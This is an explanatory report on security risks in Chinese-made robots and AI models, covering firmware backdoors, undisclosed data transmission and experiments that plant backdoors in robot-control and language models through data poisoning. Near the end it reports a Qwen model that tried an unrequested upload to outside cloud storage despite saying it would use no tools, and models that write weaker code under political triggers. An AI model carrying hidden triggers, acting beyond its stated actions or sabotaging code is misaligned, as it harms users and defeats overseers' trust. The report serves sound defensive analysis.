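An independent safety controller limits what the robot can physically do. This small separate computer, ideally from another supplier, monitors speed and force and stops the robot if either gets too high. Factories have long used such controllers with robot arms. The controller's program is simple enough to test thoroughly, and its limits apply whether a dangerous movement came from the AI model, the firmware or a hacker. The controller needs its own sensors, or compromised firmware could report a safe speed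 while the joint moved faster.

A legged robot is difficult to stop safely. Unlike a cart, which can brake, it falls over if it suddenly loses power, and a heavy humanoid could injure someone. A robot can also do serious damage while staying within its speed and force limits, for instance by slowly closing the wrong valve. These limits therefore protect people near the robot much better than they protect the water supply.

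None of these precautions helps if the maker stops selling spare legs. They also depend on knowing every way data can enter or leave the robot, so Alden's doubt about hidden channels applies here too. The utility needs to shut off the radio, which is one of the parts it couldn't judge. It could remove the radio and connect the robot through one it trusts, but that takes skilled staff, so confinement is realistic for a utility with its own network engineers and much less so for a family with a robot vacuum.

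### The exemption for modified robots

The American Security Robotics Act also contains a form of confinement, since it would let four federal departments use Chinese robots that can no longer exchange data with their makers. The U.S. Senate draft bans transfers in both directions, with the ban on sending data meant to prevent spying. The ban on downloads protects against remote commands and hostile updates, but also keeps the robot from getting security fixes directly from its maker.

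This condition is about what the robot itself can do, so a firewall elsewhere in the building might not satisfy it, and the agency may have to alter the robot, for example by removing its radio. The condition's wording doesn't clearly cover data that reaches the maker through an unrelated company in a third country.

The bill's other condition, a finding by the agency's head that the robot poses no cybersecurity risk to national security, might close that gap. Hardly any networked machine could meet that standard if it were read literally. The draft doesn't say how to test for it or require an independent examination, so much depends on the agency's judgment. The draft also doesn't require a safety controller or any limit on speed and force.

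The exemption also applies to the bill's ban on federal funding, so the Defense Department could apparently pay for a university's modified Unitree robot. The National Science Foundation could not, because it isn't one of the four exempt agencies.

Representative Elise Stefanik's House version, dated March 2026, has the same exemption. Stefanik and Senator Tom Cotton praised the robot listing in statements collected in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), so they support some confinement alongside exclusion.

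### Reactions to the 2026 listing

Robot makers' opinions of the listing depend largely on where they build. MassRobotics, a Boston nonprofit that supports robotics startups, surveyed 14 companies in August. Six (43%) considered the listing beneficial, six (43%) considered it detrimental and two (14%) expected no impact, according to Demaitre (2026), in *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions*. Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to see an advantage, while those that relied on foreign suppliers tended to expect costly disruption. The sample is tiny, but the public statements follow much the same pattern.

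Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, which both manufacture in the United States, welcomed the listing. Standard Bots had argued for such a measure at the White House and in Congress. *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes Gavin Kenneally, who runs the American robot-dog maker Ghost Robotics, as saying that "spyware on Chinese robots inside the US is an active fact". Ghost competes with Unitree, so his claim needs support from independent researchers. Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls for robots, called the ban overly broad and said it needlessly affects allies.

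Some supporters doubt that the listing will achieve much alone. Kabir (2026), whose company makes AI-powered factory robots, calls it the right decision in *GrayMatter Robotics CEO* but says protection may help only temporarily. Kabir also wants investment in American manufacturing and warns against using protection as an excuse for lower standards.

Jack Burnham, a China analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, would go further than the FCC. In FDD's *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026), he proposes revoking approvals for equipment already on the market from foreign adversaries, because the older models are just as dangerous. His proposal is more consistent than the current rule. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, praised the listing mainly as support for the American robotics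 industry.

Several market analysts expect it to hurt that industry. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that it could cut startups and researchers off from future cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis added that it may hinder American companies that want to build their robots abroad. IDC warns that for higher-value robots "the appearance of protection outpaces the reality of supply chain independence".

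Academic laboratories have a direct stake. Harvard and MIT bought Unitree robots through RoboStore, a distributor that now plans to produce its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Alden reports a backlash from unnamed prominent robotics researchers and calls their worries unfounded because of the import allowance for testing. That is probably right for most laboratories unless the FCC cuts the allowance, but the allowance doesn't help a startup that wants to sell a product built on a new Unitree body.

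Most of these reactions are about prices, supply and competition rather than what is inside a particular robot. Little, the adviser who stressed cybersecurity, told Manufacturing Dive that the "ultimate purpose" of the ban was to drive domestic production and encourage foreign suppliers to build in the United States.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of exclusion, evidence and confinement all accept that a connected robot can be dangerous. Their disagreement comes down to five questions:

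- **Do robots on sale contain hidden functions?** If almost all the known problems are accidental flaws, the case for excluding a whole country's products is weaker, and the case for ordinary security testing is stronger.
- **Can inspection find a hidden function?** If it can't, evidence will fail for the parts that matter most, and buyers will have to exclude those parts or confine them.
- **What did earlier bans achieve?** The restrictions on telecom equipment, drones and connected cars offer some evidence of whether exclusion makes buyers safer, and at what cost.
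- **What does attestation prove?** If a component can reliably prove which code it is running, the utility can check that nobody has changed the code since an inspector approved it. If the component can lie, the inspection may be out of date within a day.
- **Who could vouch for a component?** The Ohio utility may not believe a Chinese laboratory's report on the robot's legs, and the Chinese maker may refuse to show its source code to an American one.

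## What researchers have found in robot firmware, sensors and actuators

The clearest backdoor researchers have documented in a commercial robot is a remote-access service on a Unitree robot dog. Most of their other findings look like carelessness and come from robots made in several countries.

Unitree comes up more than any other manufacturer in this research, but that is weak evidence that its robots are less secure than its rivals'. Researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

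### The remote-access service on the Unitree Go1

The Go1 is a robot dog that sells in the United States for less than $4,000. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that it came with a program that connected the robot to a remote-access service once the robot was online. Anyone with the right access key could control the robot, see through its cameras and get into its owner's network. AHA!, a Texan security group, classed the service as "hidden functionality" in the official vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). The Go1's documentation didn't mention the service, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

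The service was another Chinese company's commercial product for managing equipment remotely. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, 1,919 devices had connected to it, but only two were still active. Robot dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may once have been vulnerable, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*.

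Unitree received a first, unconfirmed report over Twitter in December 2023. The researchers published their findings in March 2025, and Unitree revoked the access key within two days. But the program remained on the robots, and AHA! advised owners to disable it because the service would work again if Unitree issued a new key.

Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down, and that newer models were unaffected. It also called such services a "common feature among many robots on the market". Given this reply, the service was almost certainly there on purpose. It was an explicit path into the robot, in Thomas and Francillon's terms, and the program had to be deliberately set up to start automatically on every unit.

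The service's purpose is much less clear. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, called the service an intentional breach of national security, but Makris said the researchers couldn't tell whether Unitree wanted a surveillance backdoor or had just been sloppy. They had found remnants of an older program of the same kind and an unfinished payment page, which suggest that Unitree planned to sell remote control as a service but never launched it. They also wondered whether the page was an excuse prepared in case someone noticed, and why robots outside China enrolled too.

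The service seems most likely to have been an abandoned support tool. A company that wanted to spy on its customers could have hidden the access much better, and none of these accounts reports evidence that Unitree used it to spy. But a backdoor doesn't have to be malicious, and the service fits the definition reasonably well because Unitree installed it deliberately, didn't tell owners, and gave itself access they hadn't agreed to.

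### A flaw that could spread between Unitree robots

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how several Unitree models receive Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot. An infected robot could also use its own Bluetooth to find and infect others nearby. The published demonstration only rebooted a robot, and no one has reported an infection spreading between robots. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

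According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware. One mistake in shared firmware can therefore compromise very different machines. The entry from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, also titled *CVE-2025-35027*, lists firmware version 1.4.4 on the humanoids and 1.1.8 on the dogs.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but they ignored the message.

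This flaw looks like an accident. The software failed to check what it received, and every robot relied on the same built-in encryption keys, which are both familiar programming mistakes. A spy could in principle imitate them, but there is little outside evidence that these were deliberate. Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and said that "both answers are equally bad." That's true for someone whose robot gets hijacked, but less so for a buyer deciding whether to trust the next update, because a careless company can improve its development practices.

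Unitree's record since then is mixed. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* described weak protection of firmware updates in all of the company's current products, which could let a robot accept altered firmware as genuine. Nobody had publicly shown a way to get such firmware into the update process. In August, a researcher named Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, the developer version of the humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reports that one starts over Bluetooth and reaches the computer that controls the robot's walking.

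Unitree fixed a related flaw in its cloud service in July. But when Laflamme published on August 27, nobody could confirm which firmware version, if any, fixed the two flaws on the robot itself, as SC Media also noted. The computer that controls walking is closed, so owners have to wait for Unitree to fix it.

### Data transmission by the Unitree G1

The G1 also sends data to its maker. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that it connected to two outside servers within seconds of starting up and sent them a status report every five minutes, without telling the owner or asking for consent. They recorded ten minutes of this traffic. The reports covered:

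- battery condition
- the robot's orientation
- the torque and temperature of every joint
- which software services were running
- how much of the computer's processing power and memory was in use

The paper calls the robot a "covert surveillance node", which overstates its evidence. The robot's reports were about 4.5 kilobytes each, far too small to hold useful sound or video. The authors acknowledge that their limited inspection couldn't confirm audio or video surveillance. A longer account of the same robot, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), is less careful. Its summary lists audio and visual data among the information sent to the servers.

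The shorter paper gives a data rate of about one megabit per second for the main connection, which doesn't fit the harmless explanation either. That is more than 8,000 times the average rate such small reports would need. The paper doesn't explain the figure. It may describe short bursts, but a steady flow at that rate could carry compressed video. A longer recording of the traffic might show whether the rate is sustained.

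The researchers established that the robot could support surveillance. Its microphones, camera and lidar publish their data unencrypted on the local network, so anyone with access to that network can intercept it. The robot also has software for streaming video to the cloud. The researchers ran an AI hacking agent on the robot's computer, and it prepared attacks on Unitree's servers that they chose not to carry out. A hijacked robot could run similar tools against systems in the building where it works.

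Unitree must have built the status reports deliberately, since a program wouldn't send joint temperatures every five minutes by accident. Maintenance is the most natural explanation, since the data suits that purpose. The objection is that owners didn't know about the reports. The program that handles updates also keeps a connection to Unitree, so the company could presumably change remotely what the robot reports.

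Alias Robotics develops the kind of AI security software that the paper recommends, which is a reason to discount the paper's more dramatic language. But the authors also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison is a little odd, because it lists the G1 as having no built-in secret keys, while the rest of the paper describes keys that every unit shares. Still, if they are even roughly right about the rest of the industry, a buyer who avoids Unitree may end up with a less secure robot.

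### The DJI Romo

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal gained access to thousands of other people's DJI Romo vacuums while trying only to steer his own with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 robots. A social media post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number above 10,000.

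DJI had taken some care over privacy. DroneXL (2026) had praised the Romo for storing room maps on the robot instead of in the cloud, but that didn't protect the live camera feed. Azdoufal could apparently download floor plans anyway, according to Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*. The robots also encrypted their traffic, but this didn't help because the servers sent the data to an unauthorized user, as Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* explains.

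DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January, and it sent out automatic updates on February 8 and 10. Some problems remained at first, including a way to view video without the security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DJI reportedly paid Azdoufal $30,000, though it didn't make clear which discovery the payment was for.

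This is the easiest of the cases to judge. The flaw was probably a mistake, because a company that wanted secret access to its customers' homes would hardly give the same access to any customer. But the flaw also revealed that live video from thousands of homes was available through DJI's servers. DJI, or a government that compelled it to help, could presumably have watched that video without any backdoor. For robots that depend on the maker's cloud, a search for hidden functions may therefore miss the larger exposure, which is part of the normal design.

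According to the law firm K&L Gates, the US agencies behind the July 2026 robot listing cited the Romo flaw, the Go1 service and the Bluetooth flaw. The firm says at one point that all 7,000 vacuums were in American homes, but the press reported that they were in 24 countries.

### Robots made outside mainland China

Similar flaws exist in robots from elsewhere. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent only the names of three consumer robots and had it look for weaknesses under human supervision. It found 38. A window cleaner from the Taiwanese company HOBOT had the most, with 17. It obeyed movement commands from any device in Bluetooth range and accepted firmware data without checking for a digital signature. A nearby attacker might be able to turn off its suction while it was clinging to a window.

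American robots have had problems too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on robot dogs, cites an October 2025 advisory from INCIBE's response team about "multiple vulnerabilities" in the Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics. That company's chief executive described spyware on Chinese robots as an active fact. The public findings on Unitree robots support part of his statement. They include an undisclosed remote-access service and undisclosed data transmission, but they don't show that anyone used either for spying.

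Akerbeltz, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the first documented case of ransomware for industrial robots, targeted robots made by the Danish company Universal Robots. By 2020 researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots. Mayoral-Vilches writes that robot makers leave flaws open for several years on average, which makes Unitree's response to the Go1 disclosure comparatively quick.

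These examples make it hard to argue that accidental flaws are specific to Chinese robots. They are weaker evidence about hidden access, because none of the flaws described here in Taiwanese, American or European robots is a remote-access service that the maker installed without telling anyone. The Go1 still stands out in that respect. If Unitree is right that such services are common, researchers should be able to find more of them, including in Western robots.

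Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that their AI agent made these assessments three to five times faster than human experts would, although they didn't measure the times under controlled conditions. Faster testing may soon help buyers compare robots from different countries, but it would help attackers do the same.

### Motor controllers and sensors

All of these cases involve a robot's main computers, its radios or its maker's servers. Much less is public about the small processors in motors and sensors.

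The best-known experiment, *Rogue Robots*, used an industrial arm from the Swiss company ABB. According to *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security, the security company Trend Micro subtly changed the arm's control settings, and the arm then moved inaccurately without detecting anything wrong. An error like this could be more dangerous than an obvious failure. If the pump-station robot's arm stopped working, the utility would send a person, but if the arm left a valve slightly open and the robot reported it closed, the utility might not notice for days.

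More recently, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the Hypershell X, an exoskeleton that straps to a person's legs and helps them walk. It has two motors, each with its own controller. Anyone in Bluetooth range could connect and send it commands, including motor commands, and its firmware updates had no digital signature. The researchers also noticed a possible programming error that might reverse a motor's settings, but they didn't confirm it with a test. They rated all 12 flaws they found as critical or high severity.

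Researchers have studied false sensor readings more often, usually by interfering with the sensor from outside. They have created false lidar readings, blinded cameras and used sound to disturb the gyroscopes that measure rotation. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici also describe an attack called FusionRipper, in which false GPS signals gradually shifted a machine's estimate of its own position. The machine combined readings from several sensors, which should expose a single wrong one, but the attack set off no alarm.

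All of these experiments fooled a working sensor by manipulating its surroundings. A sensor with malicious firmware could probably do the same damage more easily, since it wouldn't need an attacker nearby and the rest of the robot already accepts its output as accurate. This is an inference that the experiments didn't test. Mayoral-Vilches points out that most of the 89 studies in the review examine isolated weaknesses rather than the takeover of a robot in ordinary use.

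No one appears to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a commercial robot's motor controller or sensor. The closest case is Mayoral-Vilches' remark that Quarta and colleagues found "firmware backdoors" when they examined an industrial robot controller in 2017. He doesn't describe the backdoors or say whether anyone planted them on purpose. An industrial robot's controller is also the computer that runs the whole arm, not the small motor-control circuit at each joint.

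This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked. *Not an Accident* (2026), an October paper on the software that keeps humanoids from colliding with things, lists privacy risks and known flaws in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging of commercial humanoids, but says the robots' control and safety mechanisms have received little attention. Network flaws are also much easier to find than firmware flaws. A researcher can watch a robot's traffic with a laptop, but usually has to open a motor controller and extract its firmware before studying it.

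### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

The closest case of suspected hidden hardware involves solar inverters, which convert the electricity from solar panels into the form that the grid uses. Like robots, they often come from China and accept updates over a network. In May 2025, Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One source said the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

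A hidden cellular radio would be a serious problem for a buyer who relies on confinement. Utilities typically put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer, and a radio with its own connection would bypass it. Experts told Reuters that someone could use such devices to switch off inverters remotely and destabilize the grid.

But Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who identified no manufacturers and gave no numbers. The security expert Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that the undocumented functions might not be malicious.

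The department then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026 that the resulting analysis, dated January 20, found "no definitive evidence" of deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documentation, but the department judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional". According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the department explained such mismatches by saying that the documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has activated. For example, a company might buy a standard chip that includes a radio, leave the radio switched off and not mention it.

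This inspection is good evidence that hidden radios are not widespread in Chinese inverters, but it could easily have missed rare ones. If one inverter in ten had a hidden device, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one in a hundred did, the sample would miss them all about three times out of four. Hidden devices could be that rare, because a government that wanted to sabotage a particular utility would need to alter only that utility's equipment. The news accounts of the analysis don't say that the laboratories inspected any batteries, so the original story's claim about batteries remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

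Investigators in Denmark found undocumented components in imported energy equipment, but the trade group Green Power Denmark later said that the equipment was not from the solar sector and had no link to the American reports.

The FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List in July 2026, six months after the department's analysis. In the passages the FCC quoted, the government based its determination on the inverters' ordinary remote connections, not on secret radios. Robots may have openly installed radios with much the same effect. One of the three robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, a Hookii lawnmower, has a cellular modem that gives it a data connection outside the owner's network, so blocking it at the home router would not have cut it off. The mower transmitted its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property.

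## What experiments show about backdoors in robot model weights

Researchers have planted working backdoors in the AI models that control robots, mostly in simulation and in a few cases on a real robot arm. No one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model released by a laboratory.

A backdoor in model weights is a learned behavior that appears when the model sees or reads a trigger chosen by the attacker. Until then, the model works normally. The pump-station robot might read gauges correctly for months, then close the wrong valve when the trigger appears. Thomas and Francillon found explicit paths in code from the trigger to the harmful action. Weights contain no such path, because the same numbers can produce both the hidden behavior and the robot's ordinary movements.

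### Where a backdoor could enter

Even someone outside the laboratory that trains a model can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data that make the model misbehave under chosen conditions (data poisoning). Language models learn from text collected across the public web, where almost anyone can post. Robot models also learn from recorded demonstrations of tasks. These recordings are harder for a stranger to reach, but a contractor who makes them could tamper with them.

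The laboratory could also train a backdoor into the base model before publishing it, perhaps because of a rogue employee or a government order. The local software firm could add one while adapting the model to the pump station. The firm knows the building and the robot's duties, so it could choose a much more useful trigger than a laboratory that has never heard of the utility.

Someone could also upload an altered copy of the model to a download site. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Fedasiuk presents this as evidence that poisoned models are already a real problem, but a suspicious file may contain ordinary malicious software, and the figure doesn't show how many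 of these models, if any, had backdoors in their weights. A digital signature can expose a swapped copy, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

A ban on Chinese models would protect the utility from a Chinese laboratory acting on Beijing's orders. It would do little against a dishonest employee at the software firm in Ohio, or against poisoned web pages, which an American laboratory can collect as easily as a Chinese one.

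### The AttackVLA experiments

The main comparison of these attacks on robot models is *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025), which tested three openly available VLA models: OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. Most of the tests used four sets of ten tasks in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The researchers also tried three of the attacks on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast.

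Two earlier types of backdoor made the simulated arm fail its task or stop moving in 88% to 99% of trials, on average across the three models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these rates include some failures the backdoor didn't cause. One backdoored version of SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the longest tasks even when nothing activated the backdoor, so a failure rate near 100% on those tasks is weak evidence that the backdoor works.

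Li and colleagues then built a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a different task, chosen by the attacker, from start to finish. This is harder because the arm has to make a series of correct movements. The backdoor worked in 58.4% of simulated trials on average.

| Model and setting | Completed its normal task, backdoor inactive | Completed the attacker's task, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
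| OpenVLA, simulation | 87.6% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast, simulation | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| π0-fast, real arm | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The backdoor's success rate varied widely across models and tasks. It succeeded every time on one set of OpenVLA tasks but 10% of the time on one set of π0-fast tasks. On the longest tasks, it succeeded in 28% of trials across the three models. The paper gives two different averages for π0-fast, 43% in its introduction and 48% in its main results. Using the lower number would reduce the overall average to about 57%.

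Li and colleagues report that the backdoored models still did their normal work about as well as before. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for the untouched OpenVLA model, which average 76.5% on the same four sets of tasks. The backdoored version scored higher, which supports the claim for OpenVLA, although the test conditions may have differed. The 60% on the real arm is harder to interpret, since an untouched model might also have failed often.

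An attacker who only wants to disrupt a robot may not need a backdoor. Li and colleagues also gave untouched models manipulated images and instructions, and some of these attacks made OpenVLA fail in every simulated trial. On the real arm, one such attack caused failure in 42.5% of trials, while a backdoor meant to freeze the arm worked in 20%. The main advantage of a backdoor is control, because none of the attacks on untouched models made the robot complete a long task chosen by the attacker.

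Most defenses in the study left the targeted backdoor working in more than half of trials. The only ones that stopped it completely also stopped the robot from doing any of its normal tasks.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a backdoor in a base model can survive a buyer's further training on clean data. So the software firm in Ohio can't assume that its own training would remove a backdoor from a model it downloaded. In November, Huang and colleagues reported that poisoning about 1% of the training data was enough to create a backdoor that redirects a robot to another task.

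### Poisoned language models

A VLA model is built around a language model, so backdoors in language models also matter to a buyer. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known early study. The team trained language models to write secure code in normal use and to insert flaws under a chosen condition. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. One method, in which trainers provoke bad behavior to correct it, seemed to teach the models to hide the backdoor better.

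The *Sleeper Agents* team controlled the training, so its results don't show whether an outsider could plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied that question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers).

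Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with only 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

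The 250 documents were a surprisingly small number, but the backdoor they planted only made the models produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that so few documents could plant a complex behavior in one of the most advanced models. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch languages, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

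*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model run an attacker's command. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text from which their models first learned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this training and was stronger in larger models. In the more effective of two setups, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test requests, compared with 13% for the smallest. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

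The largest model in that study had only 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of its training text was about 240 times the amount of text in 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues still saw some attacks on this model succeed when they cut the poisoned text to roughly the amount in 250 documents. An outsider might therefore be able to plant a harmful behavior with fairly little text, though probably not a reliable one.

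Larger models aren't always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that poisoned online discussions made models favor particular answers. Later training on clean instructions left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. One possible explanation is that this bias affects many ordinary answers, so later training tends to correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training. Neither study tested this. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed, so 250 documents is not a universal threshold.

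### Tests of released Chinese models

The serious security weaknesses that US government evaluations have found in some Chinese models are vulnerabilities, not backdoors. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

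Anyone can exploit these weaknesses, including criminals with no connection to DeepSeek. The weaknesses are a good reason not to put that model in charge of a pumping station, but they aren't evidence that DeepSeek planted anything.

Some newer Chinese models are more secure. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from a Beijing company, and ran them on their own servers. None of the publicly available attacks they tried hijacked it. It resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other openly published models in the comparison, but not for as long as the closed American ones. Rejecting GLM-5.2 because of DeepSeek's results would mean judging it by its country of origin.

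These evaluations provide little evidence about backdoors either way. The GLM-5.2 tests cover the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its refusals of harmful requests, and CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares abilities. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The language-model experiments support this warning, but their results apply equally to American models.

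### Flawed code and a blocked upload

Some Chinese models write worse code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject, which looks more like sabotage. The American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers and gave it 50 coding tasks with various descriptions of the customer. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), 19% of the model's answers had security flaws when the request didn't describe the customer. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model. DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

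CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate certain groups and places with something bad. That association could then affect unrelated work. Researchers have similarly found that training other models on one narrow kind of bad behavior led to bad behavior elsewhere.

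The size of the increase is uncertain. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 descriptions, and the Tibet example is one of the results it chose to highlight. It used another AI model to grade the code, which was 91% accurate on the 85 answers that a person checked.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reported a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apps the model wrote were 19% more likely to be hackable if the request said they were for an American defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, removed the model's political alignment. This fits the side-effect explanation but doesn't rule out that someone trained both the alignment and the flaws into the model. Hirundo sells this kind of fix, so the result needs independent confirmation.

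Sabotage is the less likely explanation in both cases. A saboteur would probably want a larger effect and a condition that testers were less likely to try. But a saboteur might prefer a backdoor that looks like a side effect of political training, much like the deniable backdoors that Thomas and Francillon describe.

Another suspicious case also involved one of Alibaba's Qwen models. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model, which had been asked to write a rule for detecting attacks, had tried to upload a test string to Alibaba's cloud storage. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection. Wes (2026) notes in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools.

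In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the moment of a model's upload attempt 64 times. The upload destinations varied, according to Wes. This makes a planted backdoor less likely, because someone who wanted to collect stolen data would presumably send it to an address they controlled. The upload attempt is still a good reason to limit what such a model can connect to.

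### From laboratory arms to working robots

The experiments on real arms show that a backdoor can redirect a physical robot, but not that it can do so reliably. Huang and colleagues' arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, and they describe their results as evidence of feasibility. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task, but even their untouched model completed only 29.3% of tasks on a real arm, so it's hard to tell how many failures the backdoor caused.

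This unreliability may be temporary. A backdoor that makes a robot carry out a whole task depends on the robot's own skill, so such attacks may become more reliable as robots do. A backdoor also doesn't have to reduce ordinary performance much. In Huang and colleagues' real-arm trials, the untouched model completed 62.5% of its normal tasks and the backdoored one completed 60%, a difference a buyer would be unlikely to notice.

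The attacks in these studies are more feasible for a malicious supplier, such as a laboratory or software firm, than for an outsider who can only post text on the web. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the base model before its release, and Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the adaptation training. None of these experiments tested whether poisoned web text used to train a language model could affect the movements of a robot built on it.

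The experiments also used robot arms at a table with a few objects, whereas the pump-station robot walks through a building in changing light, and its software firm may retrain the model repeatedly. Huang and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoor works in unfamiliar surroundings. A foreign laboratory could not change the utility's copy after the download, so it would also have to choose in advance a condition to trigger the backdoor that was likely to occur at the pumping station but unlikely to occur during anyone's tests.

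If a backdoor reached the robot, neither a firewall nor a safety controller could be relied on to stop the robot from closing the wrong valve. A separate lock on the valve that a person has to release would prevent that, even if nobody discovered the backdoor.

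## Whether inspection can find a hidden function

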